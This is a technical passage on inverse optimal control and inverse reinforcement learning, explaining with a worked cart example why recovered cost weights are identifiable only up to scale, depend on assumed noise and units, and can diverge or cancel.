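# Identifiability and scale of recovered weights in inverse optimal control

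## What an inverse method takes in and what its weights mean

Inverse optimal control (IOC) infers a cost function from behaviour that an analyst assumes to be optimal or nearly optimal. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer specifies a cost, such as fuel used plus distance from a target, and computes the motion that minimises it. For example, in IOC, a biomechanist who has recorded people reaching for a cup may want to know which trade-off between effort, smoothness and speed would make those arm paths optimal. Economists apply the same approach to purchase records, and roboticists apply it to flights by expert pilots. Machine-learning researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and usually look for a reward to maximise instead of a cost to minimise.

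Rudolf Kalman asked in the 1960s when a given linear controller is optimal for some cost, and *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) traces the field back to him. According to *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018), the usual modern approach is to write the unknown cost as a weighted sum of features that the analyst picks in advance. The result is a short list of weights. These often can't be read as the agent's priorities, because different lists can explain the same motion equally well, the overall size of the numbers is often arbitrary, and some of them come out very large or negative.

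### The forward problem

Every inverse method presupposes a forward problem, the one that the observed agent is supposed to be solving:

$$\min_{x,u}\ \int_0^T w\cdot\varphi(x(t),u(t))\,dt \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot x=f(x,u),\quad x(0)=x_0 .$$

The state $x$ contains quantities such as joint angles and velocities, the control $u$ is what the agent chooses at each moment, and the dynamics $f$ describe how the state responds. Each feature in the list $\varphi$ is a known function of state and control, such as squared torque. Each weight in $w$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes one feature. In discrete time, a sum replaces the integral.

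Changing the weights can change the motion a lot. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, simulated a two-joint arm reaching for a fixed point, using five candidate features. With all the weight on squared torque, the arm first swings backwards so that gravity helps it gain speed. With all the weight on hand velocity, the hand moves in a straight line.

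Much of the theory of recovered weights rests on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a forward problem with a simple solution. The LQR controls a linear system $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ to minimize a quadratic cost $\int (x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru)\,dt$, sometimes with a terminal cost $x(T)^\top Hx(T)$ added. The matrix $Q$ penalizes deviations of the state from zero, and $R$ penalizes control effort. If both are diagonal, their diagonal entries are weights on squared features. The optimal control is $u=-Kx$, where the feedback gain $K$ determines how strongly the controller responds per unit of deviation. $K$ varies with time over a finite horizon, but over an infinite horizon it is constant and equals $R^{-1}B^\top P$, where $P$ solves the Riccati equation $A^\top P+PA-PBR^{-1}B^\top P+Q=0$.

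The smallest case needs no matrices. Take a cart on a rail whose velocity is the control, so $\dot x=u$, starting at $x(0)=1$, with cost $\int_0^\infty (w_1x^2+w_2u^2)\,dt$. Under $u=-kx$ the position decays as $e^{-kt}$ and the total cost works out to $(w_1+w_2k^2)/(2k)$. Setting the derivative in $k$ to zero gives

$$k=\sqrt{w_1/w_2}.$$

With $w=(4,1)$, the best gain is 2, which gives a cost of 2. A gain of 1 gives a cost of 2.5, and a gain of 3 gives about 2.17.

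### The inverse problem, its signs and the word "imputed"

An inverse method takes in one or more observed trajectories, the dynamics $f$ and the list of features $\varphi$, and returns the weights $w$. For the cart, an observer sees $x=e^{-2t}$ and $u=-2e^{-2t}$, assumes the dynamics $\dot x=u$ and the features $x^2$ and $u^2$, and wants to find the two weights. The recording does not supply the dynamics or the features.

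The sign of a weight depends on whether the author minimises a cost or maximises a reward. A reward is a cost with its sign flipped, so a weight of 3 on squared torque in a cost becomes −3 in the matching reward, and both describe an agent that avoids torque. Some papers mix the conventions in one formula. Keshavarz and colleagues model a shopper who minimises the price paid minus a utility $U(x)$, and they choose a quadratic utility whose matrix has no positive eigenvalues. This condition only keeps the utility concave, so an extra unit of a product never adds more satisfaction than the one before it.

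Keshavarz and colleagues call an objective found from observed decisions an *imputed* objective, a term that does not imply the agent actually uses it. An objective is consistent with the data if every observed decision is optimal under it, so an agent can behave consistently with a cost it has never represented. In one experiment, they simulated a system with ten state variables and four inputs under a receding-horizon controller, which plans several steps ahead, applies the first move and then plans again. From the first 100 steps they imputed a quadratic function such that each of the controller's moves nearly minimises the sum of that function and the known cost of the current step. A new controller built on the imputed function had an average cost of 173.4 over 1,000 steps, compared with 173.0 for the original. The function reproduces the original controller's behaviour closely, even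 though that controller plans over several steps and does not use it.

### Residual methods

Estimators of $w$ fall into three families, which differ mainly in how they measure the mismatch between a candidate cost and the data. Residual methods measure how badly the observed trajectory violates the conditions that any optimal trajectory must meet.

Those conditions come from the minimum principle of optimal control. It uses a function called the Hamiltonian,

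$$H=w\cdot\varphi(x,u)+p\cdot f(x,u),$$

where the costate $p(t)$ has one entry per state variable. The costate is a marginal cost: it gives the rise in the remaining cost if the state at time $t$ were slightly higher. Along an optimal trajectory there must exist a costate for which

$$\dot p=-\nabla_x H,\qquad 0=\nabla_u H .$$

The forward problem is to find the trajectory given $w$, which usually means solving difficult nonlinear equations. An inverse method starts with the trajectory and solves for $w$ and $p$, and the equations are linear in those unknowns.

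Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, turn this into an algorithm. They stack the unknowns into $z(t)=(w,p(t))$ and write $v(t)=\dot p(t)$. The amount by which the two conditions fail at time $t$ is then a residual

$$r(t)=F(t)\,z(t)+G(t)\,v(t).$$

The matrix $F$ holds derivatives of the features and the dynamics, evaluated along the recording, and $G$ only places $v$ in the costate equation. Johnson and colleagues minimise $\int\|r\|^2dt$. Since $w$ is constant and $v$ is the derivative of $p$, this is an LQR problem with $z$ as the state and $v$ as the control. One backward pass through a Riccati equation gives the smallest achievable violation for any starting value $z(0)$, which is $z(0)^\top P(0)z(0)$. A least-squares step then finds the best $z(0)$, whose leading entries are the weights. All zeros would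 satisfy the equations trivially, so Johnson and colleagues fix one weight, typically at 1.

The cart shows the procedure by hand. Its Hamiltonian is $H=w_1x^2+w_2u^2+pu$, and the conditions read

$$\dot p=-2w_1x,\qquad 0=2w_2u+p .$$

Substituting $u=-2e^{-2t}$ into the right-hand equation gives $p=4w_2e^{-2t}$, so $\dot p=-8w_2e^{-2t}$. The left-hand equation requires $\dot p=-2w_1e^{-2t}$. Both hold exactly when $w_1=4w_2$. For a wrong candidate such as $w=(1,1)$, the costate that satisfies the right-hand equation violates the left-hand one by $6e^{-2t}$.

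These are first-order conditions, like finding where a slope is zero, so they do not guarantee a minimum. The weights $(-4,-1)$ also satisfy $w_1=4w_2$, but under them the observed motion comes from the worst choice of gain. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) raises the related objection that minimum-principle methods recover a cost under which the data are only locally optimal, so a controller built from that cost may perform poorly. This objection does not apply to the convex problems that Keshavarz and colleagues study, where any feasible point that satisfies the first-order conditions is a global optimum.

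### Bilevel methods

Bilevel methods compare trajectories directly. For each candidate $w$ they solve the forward problem, obtain a predicted trajectory $(x_w,u_w)$, and measure its distance from the observed one $(x^*,u^*)$:

$$\min_w \int_0^T \left\|(x_w,u_w)-(x^*,u^*)\right\|^2dt .$$

An outer loop adjusts $w$ and an inner loop solves the optimal control problem for each candidate $w$, hence the name. For the cart, the candidate $(1,1)$ predicts a gain of 1 and the path $e^{-t}$. The squared error integrates to 1/12 for the position and 1/6 for the velocity, for a total of 1/4. This total falls to zero when $w_1/w_2=4$. Katja Mombaur and colleagues used this scheme in 2010 to model the paths people take when walking to a goal, and then implemented the model on a humanoid robot.

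The bilevel method takes more computation than the residual method. In the LQR tests of Johnson and colleagues, it needed about 129 forward solutions per problem, while the residual method needed none. Some IRL algorithms also need repeated forward solutions, but they compare trajectories more coarsely, using only the feature totals $\mu=\int\varphi\,dt$. They search for weights under which the expert's totals score better than those of every alternative by a margin.

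Residual methods are fast but sensitive to noise, because they insert the measured trajectory, with its errors, into equations that only an optimal trajectory can satisfy. Bečanović and colleagues cite earlier work in which a very small amount of noise led to a completely different set of weights. Their remedy keeps the trajectory-matching objective but replaces the inner loop with its optimality conditions. A solver then searches jointly over the weights, the costates and a predicted trajectory, which must satisfy the conditions exactly but only has to lie near the data. On the two-joint arm, this cut the average computing time from 8.24 seconds to 0.549 seconds. The two formulations are not strictly equivalent, because the optimality conditions also admit saddle points and maxima, though none appeared in their simulations.

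### Probabilistic methods

People do not repeat the same movement identically, and a model in which only the single best trajectory can occur has no room for that. Probabilistic methods suppose that the agent tends towards cheap behaviour but sometimes picks worse. If a path $\tau$ has feature totals $\mu(\tau)$, its probability is

$$p(\tau)=\frac{\exp(-\beta\,w\cdot\mu(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp(-\beta\,w\cdot\mu(\tau'))},$$

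and the estimator picks the $w$ that makes the observed paths most likely. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent takes the better option. Suppose there are only two routes, with costs 1 and 2. At $\beta=1$ the agent takes the cheaper one about 73% of the time, at $\beta=5$ more than 99%. Differentiating the log-likelihood shows what the fit does: it stops when the average feature totals in the data equal the averages that the model predicts. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this approach to IRL in 2008 under the name maximum entropy, since among all path distributions with the right feature averages it picks the most spread-out one.

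Econometricians developed nearly the same model separately, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their model, the agent always takes the best action, but a private random shock that the researcher cannot see shifts the value of each action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with standard shocks (Gumbel, unit scale, mean zero) this agent chooses exactly like one that earns a bonus for unpredictability. Both follow the rule $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp Q(s,a)$, where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of what follows. Logs of states and actions therefore cannot be used to tell the two models apart. Kang also warns against confusing this rule with the formula for whole paths, which reweights trajectories by their accumulated one-step scores. The two differ because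 an agent planning in a random world has to weigh each action by where it may lead.

Choosing a family therefore also means choosing an assumption about where error comes from. Johnson and colleagues assume perfect measurements and an agent that is only approximately optimal. A bilevel fit treats the agent as exactly optimal for some $w$ and attributes any remaining mismatch to measurement error or a poor model. A likelihood places the error in the agent's choices and specifies its distribution. On the cart's exact data, the residual and bilevel calculations both give the ratio of 4 to 1. On noisy data, the families can return different weights from the same recording even when every calculation is correct.

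### Identifiability, noise and missing features

Under the stated model, weights are *identifiable* if unlimited perfect data of the given kind would determine them. They are *identifiable up to scale* if such data would determine them except for a common positive factor. Jin and colleagues, for instance, count a recovery as successful when the estimate is proportional to the true weights.

The phrase "of the given kind" is needed because a cart that starts at zero stays there. Every optimality condition then reads $0=0$, and any positive weights fit, however long the observer watches. Identifiability also depends on what the observer records. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, study a model in which the weight on control effort is fixed in advance, which sets the scale. They call the true weights locally identifiable if no other nearby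 weights produce the same optimal response. When the response varies smoothly with the weights, the true weights are locally identifiable if every small change in them shifts the recorded quantities to first order. If the observer sees states but not controls, a shift in the controls alone does not count.

Local identifiability does not rule out quite different weights that fit the data equally well. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) treats this as a question about how many solutions a system of polynomial equations has. If there are finitely many, a computer can list them and check whether there is only one. Otherwise, the infinitely many solutions form a continuum of objectives that fit the data equally well.

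Yu and Wang treat noise in a separate proposition. Suppose that near the true weights the misfit grows at least as fast as $\gamma$ times the squared distance from them. A data error of size $\delta$ then moves a nearby estimate by at most $C\delta$, where $C$ is inversely proportional to $\gamma$. Identifiable weights can therefore still be badly determined if $\gamma$ is tiny. This amplification of data errors is usually called *conditioning*. With $w_2$ fixed at 1 for the cart, $w_1=k^2$, so an observer who reads the gain $k$ as 2.1 instead of 2 reports $w_1$ as 4.41 instead of 4. At a gain of 10, the same 0.1 error turns 100 into 102.01, an absolute error about five times as large. Better measurements shrink such errors but can't make unidentifiable weights recoverable.

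Jin and colleagues assume that the feature list contains every feature the true cost depends on, and suggest a generous list when the analyst is unsure. If the true cost lies outside the span of the features, there are no true weights to recover, but the method still returns weights, and they may predict well. Good prediction on similar data is therefore weak evidence that the features are right. In their shopper example, Keshavarz and colleagues generated 200 purchase decisions over five products from a utility made of square roots, then imputed a quadratic one. The relative error was 5.4% on the data used for the fit and 6% on new data. The imputed coefficients were useful for setting prices, but they didn't estimate anything in the true utility, which had no quadratic coefficients.

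Two different weight vectors can predict exactly the same behaviour, even with noiseless recordings and the right features. For the cart, $w=(4,1)$ and $w=(8,2)$ both give the gain $\sqrt{4/1}=\sqrt{8/2}=2$.

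## Why the overall size of the weights is arbitrary or set by assumed noise

The cart's two weight vectors are a case of a general rule. Suppose a path $\tau^*$ has the lowest cost under $w$ among all paths $\tau$ that the dynamics allow from the same start. Write $\mu(\tau)$ for a path's feature totals and let $\gamma$ be any positive number. Then

$$w\cdot\mu(\tau^*)\le w\cdot\mu(\tau)\ \text{ for all }\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad(\gamma w)\cdot\mu(\tau^*)\le(\gamma w)\cdot\mu(\tau)\ \text{ for all }\tau .$$

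Multiplying or dividing an inequality between two costs by a positive $\gamma$ preserves it, so $w$ and $\gamma w$ have exactly the same minimisers. A negative factor would reverse the inequality. For the cart, changing the weights from $(4,1)$ to $(8,2)$ doubles the cost of every gain. The cost rises from 2.5 to 5 for a gain of 1, from 2 to 4 for a gain of 2, and from about 2.17 to 4.33 for a gain of 3, so a gain of 2 still has the lowest cost.

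An observer of exactly optimal behaviour can at best learn the weights up to scale. Each further demonstration adds inequalities of the same form, which still hold when all the weights are multiplied by a positive constant $\gamma$, so better sensors and longer recordings don't determine the scale.

### The common factor in the LQR

In the LQR the weights sit in the matrices $Q$ and $R$, and the factor has to multiply both. Put $\gamma Q$ and $\gamma R$ into the Riccati equation and try $\gamma P$ as its solution:

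$$A^\top(\gamma P)+(\gamma P)A-(\gamma P)B(\gamma R)^{-1}B^\top(\gamma P)+\gamma Q=\gamma\left(A^\top P+PA-PBR^{-1}B^\top P+Q\right)=0 .$$

The inverse of $\gamma R$ cancels one of the two factors of $\gamma$ in the quadratic term, leaving a single $\gamma$ in front. The new gain is $(\gamma R)^{-1}B^\top(\gamma P)=R^{-1}B^\top P$, the same as the old one. Over a finite horizon, the same cancellation works at every moment if we also scale the terminal matrix $H$ by $\gamma$. Scaling only one matrix changes the behaviour. For the cart, weights of $(8,1)$ give a gain of 2.83 instead of 2.

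Qu, He and Duan (2024) call this the scalar ambiguity in *3DIOC*. They recover $Q$ and $R$ for a linear system with unknown dynamics, using one recording that exercises the system and one recording of optimal control. Their optimality condition is a set of linear equations in the entries of $Q$, the entries of $R$ and some auxiliary multipliers, with zero on the right-hand side. Multiplying any solution by a positive number gives another solution, so the equations can at best determine $Q$ and $R$ up to a common scale factor.

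Qu and colleagues prove that the true matrices are identifiable up to scale if the solutions form a single line, which an analyst can check by computing the rank of a data matrix. With one input and two outputs, $R$ has one entry and the symmetric matrix $Q$ has three distinct ones, so even the best possible data determine only three ratios among four numbers. The cart is the smallest example, since its optimality conditions reduce to $w_1-4w_2=0$, a single equation that fixes only the ratio of the two weights.

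### A cone with zero at its tip

If the recording $\tau^*$ is optimal under both $w$ and $w'$, summing the two sets of inequalities shows that it is also optimal under $w+w'$. The weights that explain a recording are therefore closed under addition as well as positive scaling, so they form a convex cone. For the cart's exact data this cone is a single ray, the pairs $(4c,c)$ with $c\ge 0$, but in other cases it can be much wider.

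The cone exists even without a list of features. In *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014) allow any continuous function of state and control as a candidate cost and prove that the costs under which given trajectories are optimal form a closed convex cone. Trajectories that cover more of the state space can shrink this cone. If the control has no influence on the motion, only one path is possible from each start, so every cost belongs to the cone.

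The tip of the cone is $w=0$. With zero weights, every path has zero cost, so every path is optimal, including the observed one. *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2018) shows how this trivial solution passes a rigorous test of optimality. The test looks for a running cost $l$ and a function $v$ of time and state that is zero at the end of the motion. The sum of $l$ and the rate of change of $v$ must be non-negative for every possible state and control, and zero along the observed path. Integrating this sum over time shows that no path can cost less than the starting value of $v$, and that the observed path costs exactly that much. The pair $l=0$, $v=0$ meets these conditions for any recording.

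Real data never satisfy the optimality conditions exactly, so analysts accept small violations. But shrinking the weights of a wrong cost toward zero shrinks its violation in proportion, so the wrong cost can appear to fit. For the cart, the candidate $(1,1)$ violated the costate equation by $6e^{-2t}$, whose square integrates to 9. The candidate $(0.01,0.01)$ has the same wrong ratio, but its squared violation integrates to only 0.0009. Johnson and colleagues hold one weight at 1 to prevent this.

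Sometimes zero is the only exact solution. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, construct an agent that chooses between two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, once in each of many states. The only feature equals 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, and its reward weight is $\theta$. If the agent picks $a_1$ in every state, any $\theta\ge 0$ explains its choices. If it picks $a_2$ in a single state, that state requires $\theta\le 0$ while the others still require $\theta\ge 0$, which leaves only $\theta=0$. One mistake in a million choices therefore rules out every informative weight. People often make mistakes, which is a strong reason to include noise in the model.

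### What a noisy agent changes

Under the probabilistic model, zero weights no longer fit all behaviour, because they imply that the agent chooses at random. That is a poor fit if the agent nearly always takes the lower-cost route. The frequency of its mistakes therefore provides information about the size of the weights that exactly optimal behaviour does not.

The observed choices give information only about the product of the inverse temperature and the weights, $\beta w$. Replacing $w$ with $\gamma w$ and $\beta$ with $\beta/\gamma$ leaves every probability the same, so a large product can come from either a strong preference or careful choice. Most analysts fix $\beta$ at a convenient value, often 1, and the reported size of $w$ depends on that value.

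Suppose two people point repeatedly at a dot, with a penalty of $we^2$ for missing by $e$ centimetres. The model predicts normally distributed misses with variance $1/(2\beta w)$. If one person's misses have a standard deviation of 1 cm, $\beta w=0.5$; if the other's have a standard deviation of 1 mm, $\beta w=50$. If the analyst sets $\beta=1$ for both, the steadier person seems to care a hundred times more about accuracy, but the difference may just as well be due to tremor or eyesight.

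Published models contain the same ambiguity in different notation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) builds on a model in which an agent heads for one subgoal at a time. The agent earns a reward $C$ at the subgoal and nothing elsewhere, and it picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. Since $Q$ is the expected discounted reward, it is $C$ times a number that depends only on how soon and how often the agent can be at the subgoal. A subgoal worth 10 with $\beta=1$ therefore produces the same behaviour as a subgoal worth 1 with $\beta=10$. Šošić and colleagues require only that $C$ be positive, and they could not learn more about it from any set of actions without knowing $\beta$.

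### Perfectly consistent choices

A traveller chooses repeatedly between routes A and B, which are identical except that B has one more unit of a feature with penalty weight $w$. The traveller picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta w})$, so $\beta w$ is the logarithm of the odds of picking A. Assuming $\beta=1$, 99 choices of A out of 100 give $w=\ln 99=4.6$, and 999 out of 1,000 give $w=\ln 999=6.9$. Assuming a different $\beta$ multiplies every estimate by the same factor.

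| Choices of A | $\beta w$ | $w$ if $\beta=10$ | $w$ if $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 22 |
| 99 of 100 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 46 |
| 999 of 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 69 |
| 100 of 100 | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

The weight in the bottom row is infinite because the traveller picks A all 100 times. With $\beta=1$, the likelihood of these choices is $(1+e^{-w})^{-100}$, which is 0.37 at $w=4.6$, 0.90 at $w=6.9$ and above 0.995 at $w=10$. It keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so no finite weight maximises it. A single choice in a hundred can therefore change the recovered weight a lot. The weight is 3.9 if the traveller picks A 98 times, 4.6 for 99 times and infinite for 100.

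Software still returns a number because it stops when the slope of the log-likelihood, $100/(1+e^w)$, gets small. A program that stops at a slope of 0.001 returns a weight of about 11.5, and one that stops at 0.000001 returns about 18.4, so the stopping rule determines the result. The data do support a lower bound. If the traveller's true probability of picking A were below about 0.97, 100 choices of A in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so weights below about 3.5 are hard to reconcile with the record.

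Statisticians call this situation separation. In logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, the coefficients diverge when some weighted sum predicts every outcome correctly. The argument carries over to any number of features. Suppose some $w$ ranks the chosen option strictly above the alternatives in every observed choice. Multiplying $w$ by a larger and larger $\gamma$ then raises the probability of every choice, and the likelihood has no maximum. But a weight vector under which every observed choice is strictly optimal is exactly what noise-free inverse optimal control looks for. For such data, the length of $w$ is arbitrary in the noise-free model and infinite in the noisy one. (Correlated features can also produce very large weights, but those tend to cancel one another.)

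*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes how the assumed noise affects a learner in this situation. The expert always moves to a state worth 1 and never to one worth −1. The learner starts with both weights at zero, and its first gradient step separates them. If the learner assumes nearly deterministic choice, that small gap already predicts the expert perfectly, so the data no longer change the weights. If it assumes nearly random choice, no gap seems large enough to explain such consistent behaviour, and the weights keep moving apart until a prior that favours small weights stops them. The paper's experiments assume a temperature of 0.01 ($\beta=100$). At that setting, a traveller who picks A 99 times out of 100 would receive a weight of 0.046.

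Recording errors affect the estimated weight in the same way as errors by the agent. If the traveller always picks A but one entry in a hundred is miscoded, the estimate is again 4.6. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, warn that a flexible reward can include the effects of observation errors, unavailable alternatives and congestion. The size of a weight can therefore depend on the quality of the data as well as on the traveller.

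### Ratios and the value of time

Economists have long dealt with the missing scale in discrete-choice models. In their random-shock models, with the usual extreme-value shocks of scale $\mu$, the choice probabilities depend only on the weighted sum of attributes divided by $\mu$, so $1/\mu$ acts as the inverse temperature. (That literature often uses $\beta$ for the weights.) Tran and colleagues list correct normalisation of scale among the conditions for interpreting a model's marginal utilities and values of time.

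The value of time is a ratio of two weights. Suppose a commuter's estimated weights are 0.1 per minute of travel and 0.5 per euro of fare. Five minutes then count as much as one euro, so the commuter's time is worth 12 euros an hour. If the shocks were twice as large and the analyst kept the same assumed scale, the estimates would fall to 0.05 and 0.25. The commuter would choose less predictably, taking a route that is 10 minutes faster and one euro more expensive 56% of the time instead of 62%. The value of time would still be 12 euros an hour, because halving both weights leaves their ratio unchanged.

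Rescaling the weights doesn't change their ratios, but the data may not determine those ratios exactly. If the commuter always takes the faster, more expensive route, the noise-free inequalities imply only that 10 minutes are worth at least one euro, so an hour is worth at least 6 euros. Pauwels and colleagues work through a comparable case in control. An agent with a top speed of 1 travels to a target, and its running cost is $1+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}u^2$, where $u$ is its speed. The constant 1 penalises time and fixes the scale, so $\alpha$ measures the penalty on effort relative to the penalty on time. For $\alpha$ above 2, the best speed is $\sqrt{2/\alpha}$, so an observed speed of 0.5 gives $\alpha=8$. For any $\alpha$ from 0 to 2, the agent travels at top speed, so observing that speed shows only that $\alpha$ is in that range.

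Reporting ratios removes the arbitrary factor but not the ordinary uncertainty in the weights. A ratio also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If the weight on fares in the commuter's model could plausibly be 0.05 or 0.5, the value of time could be 120 or 12 euros an hour.

### Units and cost contributions

Changing units changes individual weights even when the agent, the data and the scale rule stay the same. Measuring the cart's position in millimetres instead of metres multiplies every position by a thousand and every squared position by a million. To leave the cost unchanged, the weight on squared position has to fall by a factor of a million, from 4 to 0.000004. If velocity stays in metres per second, the weights $(4,1)$ become $(0.000004,1)$. Both pairs describe the same cart, but a reader who took the second at face value would conclude that position hardly matters.

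Ratios of weights have units. The cart's ratio $w_1/w_2$ equals $k^2$, so 4 means 4 per second squared, not that position is four times as important as control. Euros per minute are useful because people can picture both units, but most readers have nothing to compare with a ratio of squared torque to squared jerk (the rate of change of acceleration).

A quantity that does not depend on units is the *cost contribution* of a feature, its weight times its accumulated total along the path:

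$$c_i=w_i\int_0^T\varphi_i(x(t),u(t))\,dt .$$

For the cart with $w=(4,1)$ and gain 2, squared position accumulates to 1/4 and squared velocity to 1. Their contributions are $4\times\tfrac14=1$ and $1\times 1=1$, so each is half of the total cost of 2. If position is measured in millimetres, its square accumulates to 250,000 and its weight is 0.000004, so its contribution is again 1. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor scales every contribution equally, so each feature's share of the total doesn't change.

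A heavily penalised feature can contribute little to the cost along a path because the agent avoids it, so shares of that cost do not measure the agent's priorities. In the cart example, position contributes $w_1/(2k)$ and control contributes $w_2k/2$, and these are equal at the optimal gain, where $k^2=w_1/w_2$. With $w=(100,1)$, the gain is 10 and each contributes 5. This agent penalises position a hundred times more heavily relative to control than an agent with $w=(1,1)$, but it has the same even split because it moves fast enough to keep its position error small.

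A feature's contribution also depends on where its zero is set. Over a task of fixed duration $T$, switching a temperature feature with weight $w$ from degrees Celsius to kelvin adds $273.15\,w\,T$ to its contribution without changing any decision. A feature with a natural zero, such as squared distance from the target, avoids this problem.

### Comparing rewards and agents

The unknown scale also affects any measure of how well a candidate reward fits. Lazzati and colleagues measure the misfit of a reward $r$ by the demonstrated behaviour's shortfall under it, $J^*(r)-J^E(r)$, where $J^*(r)$ is the highest expected total reward that any behaviour can earn and $J^E(r)$ is what the expert's behaviour earns. In their example, a diner chooses among a muffin, a cake and a bad soup. The true rewards are 1, 0.99 and −1, so the diner always takes the muffin. A candidate with rewards $(0.99,1,-1)$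 puts the cake slightly above the muffin and has a shortfall of 0.01. Another candidate, $(-1,-1,1)$, makes the soup the best dish and has a shortfall of 2.

If the soup-loving candidate is divided by 1,000, it still ranks the dishes the same way, but its shortfall falls to 0.002, one fifth of the nearly correct candidate's. Lazzati and colleagues show that multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its shortfall by the same number. They restrict rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which limits how large rewards can be but still allows them to be scaled down.

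Dividing the two returns instead of subtracting them removes the effect of scale. Lazzati and colleagues consider the ratio $J^E(r)/J^*(r)$ for non-negative rewards and find that it changes when a constant is added to every reward. Such a constant has no effect on a single choice among dishes. Adding 1 to every reward in both candidates gives a ratio of 0.995 for the nearly correct one and 0 for the soup-loving one. Adding 1,001 to the soup-loving candidate instead makes its rewards $(1000,1000,1002)$ and its ratio 0.998, which is higher than the nearly correct candidate's.

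No other function of the two returns does better. Suppose a measure $f(J_1,J_2)$ stays the same when both returns are multiplied by the same positive factor or have the same constant added. Whenever $J_1>J_2$, subtracting $J_2$ from both and dividing by $J_1-J_2$ turns the pair into $(1,0)$, so $f$ has the same value for every such pair. As Lazzati and colleagues conclude, such a measure can only record which return is larger.

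The argument applies only to functions of two returns, so adding a third return avoids it. Dividing the shortfall by the gap between the best and worst dishes gives 0.005 for the nearly correct candidate and 1 for the soup-loving one, whatever the factor or the constant. However, the result depends on which third return is chosen as the reference, and in a long task the worst possible behaviour may be so bad that every ordinary shortfall looks tiny.

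The scale of a recovered reward matters when someone adds it to a cost in known units. Vuorio and colleagues use a game with two doors, where one hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. Listening for the tiger costs 1, and the expert never does it because it knows which door is which. A learner without that knowledge earns −45 on average by guessing and 9 by listening first, if listening is perfectly reliable and future rewards count in full. If the recovered values were a hundred times smaller, at 0.1 and −1, and listening still cost 1, guessing would earn −0.45 and listening −0.9, so the learner would guess. Vuorio and colleagues avoid this in their experiment by rescaling the recovered reward to run from −100 to 10 before adding the cost of exploring. This rescaling requires knowing those limits from another source.

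Comparing the weights of two agents raises the same difficulty, because each agent may have its own $\beta$. Magnitudes are comparable if both fits use the same features in the same units and there is independent evidence that the two agents, and the two sets of records, are equally noisy. Without such evidence, a common factor between the two weight vectors does not establish which agent cares more. The noise level may vary even for one person. Tran and colleagues describe route-choice models that allow the scale of the shocks to differ between parts of the road network.

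People's weights can be compared as ratios to a shared reference feature, such as money, without assuming equal noise, though the features and the choice model must still be right. Suppose commuter A's weights on a minute and a euro are $(0.1,0.5)$, B's are $(0.2,1.0)$ and C's are $(0.2,0.5)$. B's weight on time is twice A's, but both would pay 12 euros to save an hour, and B may just be the more consistent chooser. C would pay 24 euros, but nobody can tell from these choices alone whether C cares more about an hour than A does or less about a euro.

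## Weights the data cannot separate, and the large cancelling values that result

Fixing the scale, such as by setting one weight to 1, doesn't guarantee that the data determine the other weights. Two features may have influenced the recorded motion in the same way, or a feature may not have influenced it at all. For a given list of features, an analyst can detect both problems by testing a matrix computed along the recording. Recordings that barely pass this test produce fits with a huge positive weight next to a huge negative one.

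### The recovery matrix

Jin and colleagues call this the recovery matrix. They designed it for recordings that cover only part of a movement, so it has to account for what the agent does after the recording ends.

A discrete-time version of the cart shows how it works. The cart moves by $x_k=x_{k-1}+u_k$, and its cost is the sum of $w_1x_k^2+w_2u_k^2$ over all steps. With $p_k$ as the costate, the optimality conditions are

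$$p_k=p_{k+1}+2w_1x_k,\qquad 0=2w_2u_k+p_k .$$

Suppose an observer records steps 1 and 2. Substituting the left-hand condition into the right-hand one eliminates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The costate $p_3$ remains, because it depends on what happens after the recording ends. The result is two equations in three unknowns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2(x_1+x_2)&2u_1&1\\2x_2&2u_2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\\p_3\end{pmatrix}=0 .$$

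The matrix on the left is the recovery matrix $H$. Its entries are computed only from the derivatives of the features and the dynamics along the recording. The true weights and the remaining costate lie in its kernel, the set of vectors that $H$ maps to zero.

With weights $(1,2)$ and an infinite horizon, the optimal cart halves its distance at every step. Starting from 8, it moves to 4 and then to 2, with controls of −4 and −2, so

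$$H=\begin{pmatrix}12&-8&1\\4&-4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting the second row from the first gives $8w_1-4w_2=0$, so $w_2=2w_1$. The second row then gives $p_3=4w_1$. The kernel is the line through $(1,2,4)$, so the observer recovers the weights up to scale from two steps.

In general there are $r$ weights and $n$ costates, one for each state variable. The rank of $H$, the number of independent equations it contains, can't exceed $r+n-1$ (2 for the cart), because the true vector is always in the kernel. Jin and colleagues prove that if the rank equals $r+n-1$, every nonzero vector in the kernel contains the true weights multiplied by a common factor, with zeros for any features that the true cost doesn't use. The factor can be negative, so the analyst still has to choose the sign.

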